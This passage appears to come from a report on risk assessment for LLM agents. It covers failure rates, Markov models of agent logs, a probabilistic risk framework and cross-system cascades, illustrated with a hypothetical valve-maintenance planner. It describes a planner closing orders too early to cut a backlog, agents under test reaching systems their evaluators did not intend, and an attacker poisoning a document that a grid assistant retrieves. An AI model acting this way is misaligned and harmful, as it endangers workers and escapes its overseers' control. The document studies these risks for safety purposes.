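| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking the output inadequately |

These failure rates come from models from 2025 or earlier on different kinds of task, so they can't be used to estimate how often a current planner will fail. The shares also don't measure harm. Repeating a search wastes a few seconds, but failing to check a valve number may injure someone.

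How an error spreads depends partly on how the agents are connected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities for markets. In a sequential pipeline, later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident, wrong estimate. In a group whose members criticised one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Agents that sought a consensus settled near the midpoint. According to the paper, it is feasible to predict from a group's design which failures are most likely. Such predictions would be useful before deployment, but they need testing on more than three cases.

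A list of failures from one arrangement of agents may not suit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would. Some failures on Cemri and Pan's list, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise there, but new ones do, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed capability.

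To put a pathway into a risk model, an analyst also needs to know where the error began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts named the one agent mainly responsible for each failure and the step where that agent went wrong, and settled uncertain cases by discussion. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose exactly the same point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two agreed in 96%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects failures with several causes. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one dataset contains 841 errors in 148 traces, an average of nearly six per trace.

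The same comparison lists a dataset of 9,533 traces that includes errors inserted on purpose, so there is no dispute about where those errors started. For example, the plant's engineers could insert 100 wrong valve numbers into the planner's search results and count how many end up in an issued order. If 40 do, the chance that a wrong number in the results reaches an order is roughly 30% to 50%. Multiplying this by how often the search returns a wrong number gives the rate of wrong orders caused by search errors. The estimate holds only if the inserted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones, which rules out valve numbers from another plant because they would be too easy to spot.

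### Markov chains fitted to agent logs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) turns agent logs into a Markov chain. It describes each step by features such as the type of tool, an error code or a retry, and groups similar steps into states. It then counts how often the agent moves between states and how often it ends in success or failure.

A chain for the planner, with invented numbers, could have two working states:

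| Current state | Next: on track | Next: off track | Ends in success | Ends in failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Off track | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |

If Q holds the probabilities of moving between the working states, the matrix

N = (I − Q)⁻¹

gives the expected number of steps in each state before the task ends. A planner that starts on track spends 9.68 steps on track and 0.32 steps off track on average. Multiplying each by the chance of ending from that state gives a success rate of 9.68 × 0.10 ≈ 97% and a failure rate of 0.32 × 0.10 ≈ 3.2%.

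Engineers can then estimate the effect of a change without running every test again. Raising the chance of getting back on track from 20% to 30% would reduce failures to 2.4%, while halving the chance of going off track would reduce them to 1.6%. Both estimates assume that the change affects nothing else.

The method includes two checks on whether a Markov chain fits the logs. The first tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next state once the current one is known. If it does, the next state depends on more of the agent's history than the chain includes. The second compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success. Both are useful tests for the memory problem described in the section on state models.

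On seven controlled sets of simulated traces, the chain's predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the actual rates in the half of the traces held back for testing. Applying the procedure to raw traces from two widely used agent benchmarks is left for future work. The results therefore show that the procedure works on suitable data, but real agents may not produce such data.

Rare transitions are also hard to estimate. The method adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition so that none has a probability of zero. In a chain with eight working states, a transition that never occurred in 20 visits gets a probability of 1/30, or 3.3%. After 2,000 visits without an occurrence, it gets 0.05%. The 3.3% comes almost entirely from this smoothing, which matters if the transition could injure a technician.

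The states can also fail to separate correct actions from wrong ones. Orders for the right valve and the wrong valve use the same tool and return the same success code, so the program may put both in the same state. Somebody who knows the plant has to add the distinction.

### Starting from what the system can do

Logs record only what agents have already done. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start instead from what a system could do. Their framework adapts the nuclear method to general-purpose AI. Because nobody can list all the failure modes of such a system, assessors work through its aspects, which fall into four categories:

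- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as chemistry
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the parts of people's lives, society or nature that could suffer harm

For each aspect, the assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm could result if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. They look for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. They can also examine pairs of aspects, because knowledge of the plant's valves is more dangerous when combined with permission to issue orders.

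Assessors then describe each pathway in six parts. For the maintenance planner, one pathway could be:

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The planner has permission to close work orders |
| Hazard near the source | It closes an order while the work is still going on |
| Intermediate step | The control room sees no open order and reopens a valve |
| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | Other software copies the wrong status |
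| Hazard near the harm | Pressure returns to a pipe that a technician has opened |
| Terminal aspect | The technician's physical health |

Tracing forward from the planner's permission to close orders reveals this pathway. The planner may close the order because managers told it to reduce the backlog, and closing orders does that efficiently. The hazard would then come from the planner doing its assigned task well, so a test of how accurately it names valves would miss it.

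Backward tracing starts with the injured technician and looks for ways the pipe could have been under pressure. Somebody may have closed the order too soon, or the planner may have named the wrong valve, which is a hazard of incompetence. Event trees help with tracing forward, and fault trees help with tracing backward.

### From bands to a report card

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for estimates in broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Likelihood has nine levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds lower than 1:10¹². A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

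To estimate likelihood, assessors break a pathway into steps and consider how each depends on the ones before. Suppose the planner issues 500 orders a year that require a technician to work on an isolated pipe. It names the wrong valve in 0.2% of them, the supervisor overlooks 30% of those errors, and the technician's own pressure test fails to reveal the pressure 1% of the time. The expected number of technicians who open a pressurised pipe is

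500 × 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 per year

or about one in 330 years. If the supervisor overlooks 60% of the errors, it is one in 170 years. A band from one in 100 to one in 1,000 contains both, so the assessors don't need to argue about the difference.

Overlooking a dependence can have a much larger effect. Suppose the planner also writes the instructions for the pressure test and sends the technician to the wrong gauge because it has confused the pipes. If the test then fails 30% of the time instead of 1%, the result is 0.09 per year, or one in 11 years. A rough guess about the supervisor is good enough for choosing a band, but wrongly assuming that the test is independent of the planner can lead to the wrong band.

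The report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Team members first make their own estimates, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. The final result uses the highest estimate that is still well justified, so that averaging doesn't hide a single serious pathway.

A maximum doesn't add risks together, though. If ten independent pathways each have a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 100, but the report card will show the level for one in 1,000. Splitting one pathway into ten variants can therefore make the system look safer, much as splitting a row did in the hospital's FMEA. A careful reader can notice this from a second output, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

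The evidence for the framework so far is mainly expert review. Specialists from high-risk industries valued how it divides scenarios into steps, records uncertainty and traces in both directions. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. At publication, the accompanying spreadsheet was an alpha version in initial user testing. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that rare or unprecedented events provide little data for checking the estimates, and that different assessments may not give exactly the same result.

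A plant could test the second point with little effort by giving several teams the same planner and comparing their pathways and bands. It would probably choose one of the framework's shallower settings, because the full version covers harms to whole societies and takes considerable time and expertise.

### Spread between connected systems

An error in one plant's planner can also affect other companies. In *SoK*, a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) call this cross-system cascade risk. A local failure, attack or bad decision spreads through technical, informational, organisational or supply-chain links. For example, two power companies with no cable between them can still use the same language model, supplier's manual or automatic update.

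In the review's main scenario, a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant retrieves, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator under time pressure accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The action increases the stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and delay the recovery. An honest mistake in the document could spread in the same way without an attacker.

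Operators that share a supplier are more likely to fail together. Suppose ten operators each have a 1% chance per year of acting on a dangerous recommendation. If their failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is 0.4%. If all the recommendations come from one shared document, there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but neighbouring grids can help one operator in trouble far more easily than ten at once.

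Thapa and colleagues recommend mapping dependencies and limiting an assistant's authority, its connections and the possible consequences of its actions. Their review is a qualitative synthesis organized around five questions, each with ten sub-questions. It doesn't estimate how likely a cascade is. It is most useful for finding dependencies that a plant's own diagrams leave out, such as a manual used by all of one supplier's customers.

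A map of intended connections may still omit paths that an AI system can take. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems that their evaluators had not meant to include. The path they took was missing from the risk model.

### Scenarios or networks

The September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two structures for a risk model: a set of scenarios, each with its own estimates of likelihood and severity, and a Bayesian network, in which different paths can share causes. The twenty-two experts at the workshop didn't settle on a structure, and the paper is meant to clarify the open questions rather than answer them.

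The difference matters for the planner if both it and the supervisor rely on the same plant drawing. Suppose the drawing is out of date for 1% of orders. In those cases, the planner names the wrong valve 15% of the time and the supervisor overlooks the error 90% of the time. With a correct drawing, the figures are 0.05% and 30%. The planner's overall error rate is still 0.2%. A scenario that multiplies this by the supervisor's usual 30% predicts a wrong, unnoticed valve in 0.06% of orders. A network with the drawing as a shared cause gives

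0.01 × 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15%

Assessors who thought of the drawing could get the same result by writing two scenarios, one for each state of the drawing. The network makes such shared causes harder to overlook, but it needs more numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the calculation also becomes harder to run as the network grows. The network's diagram also has to exist before the agent runs, so it can leave out a route the agent finds for itself.

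Jackson and colleagues call the Wisakanto framework robust and say that both structures can build on it. Wisakanto co-wrote the workshop paper, so this isn't an independent endorsement. The paper also focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, so it doesn't test any of these methods on an industrial agent.

Its open questions on validation include how to measure the quality of a risk model, how to track its assumptions and who should check it. Jackson and colleagues separate problems caused by missing data from conceptual disagreements and institutional barriers. For the planner, missing data may be the easiest of these to address. The plant can measure how often supervisors overlook errors by inserting wrong valve numbers into draft orders and removing them before anyone acts on the orders.

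The planner's own error rate is harder to measure. If it were 0.2%, the plant would expect only one wrong valve a year in its 500 relevant orders. A year with no wrong valves would still be compatible with a rate of 0.6%. Ten such plants could pool their records and expect ten wrong valves a year, provided they all used the same version of the agent for similar work. Extreme-value forecasts could also help identify the fault reports most likely to mislead the planner.
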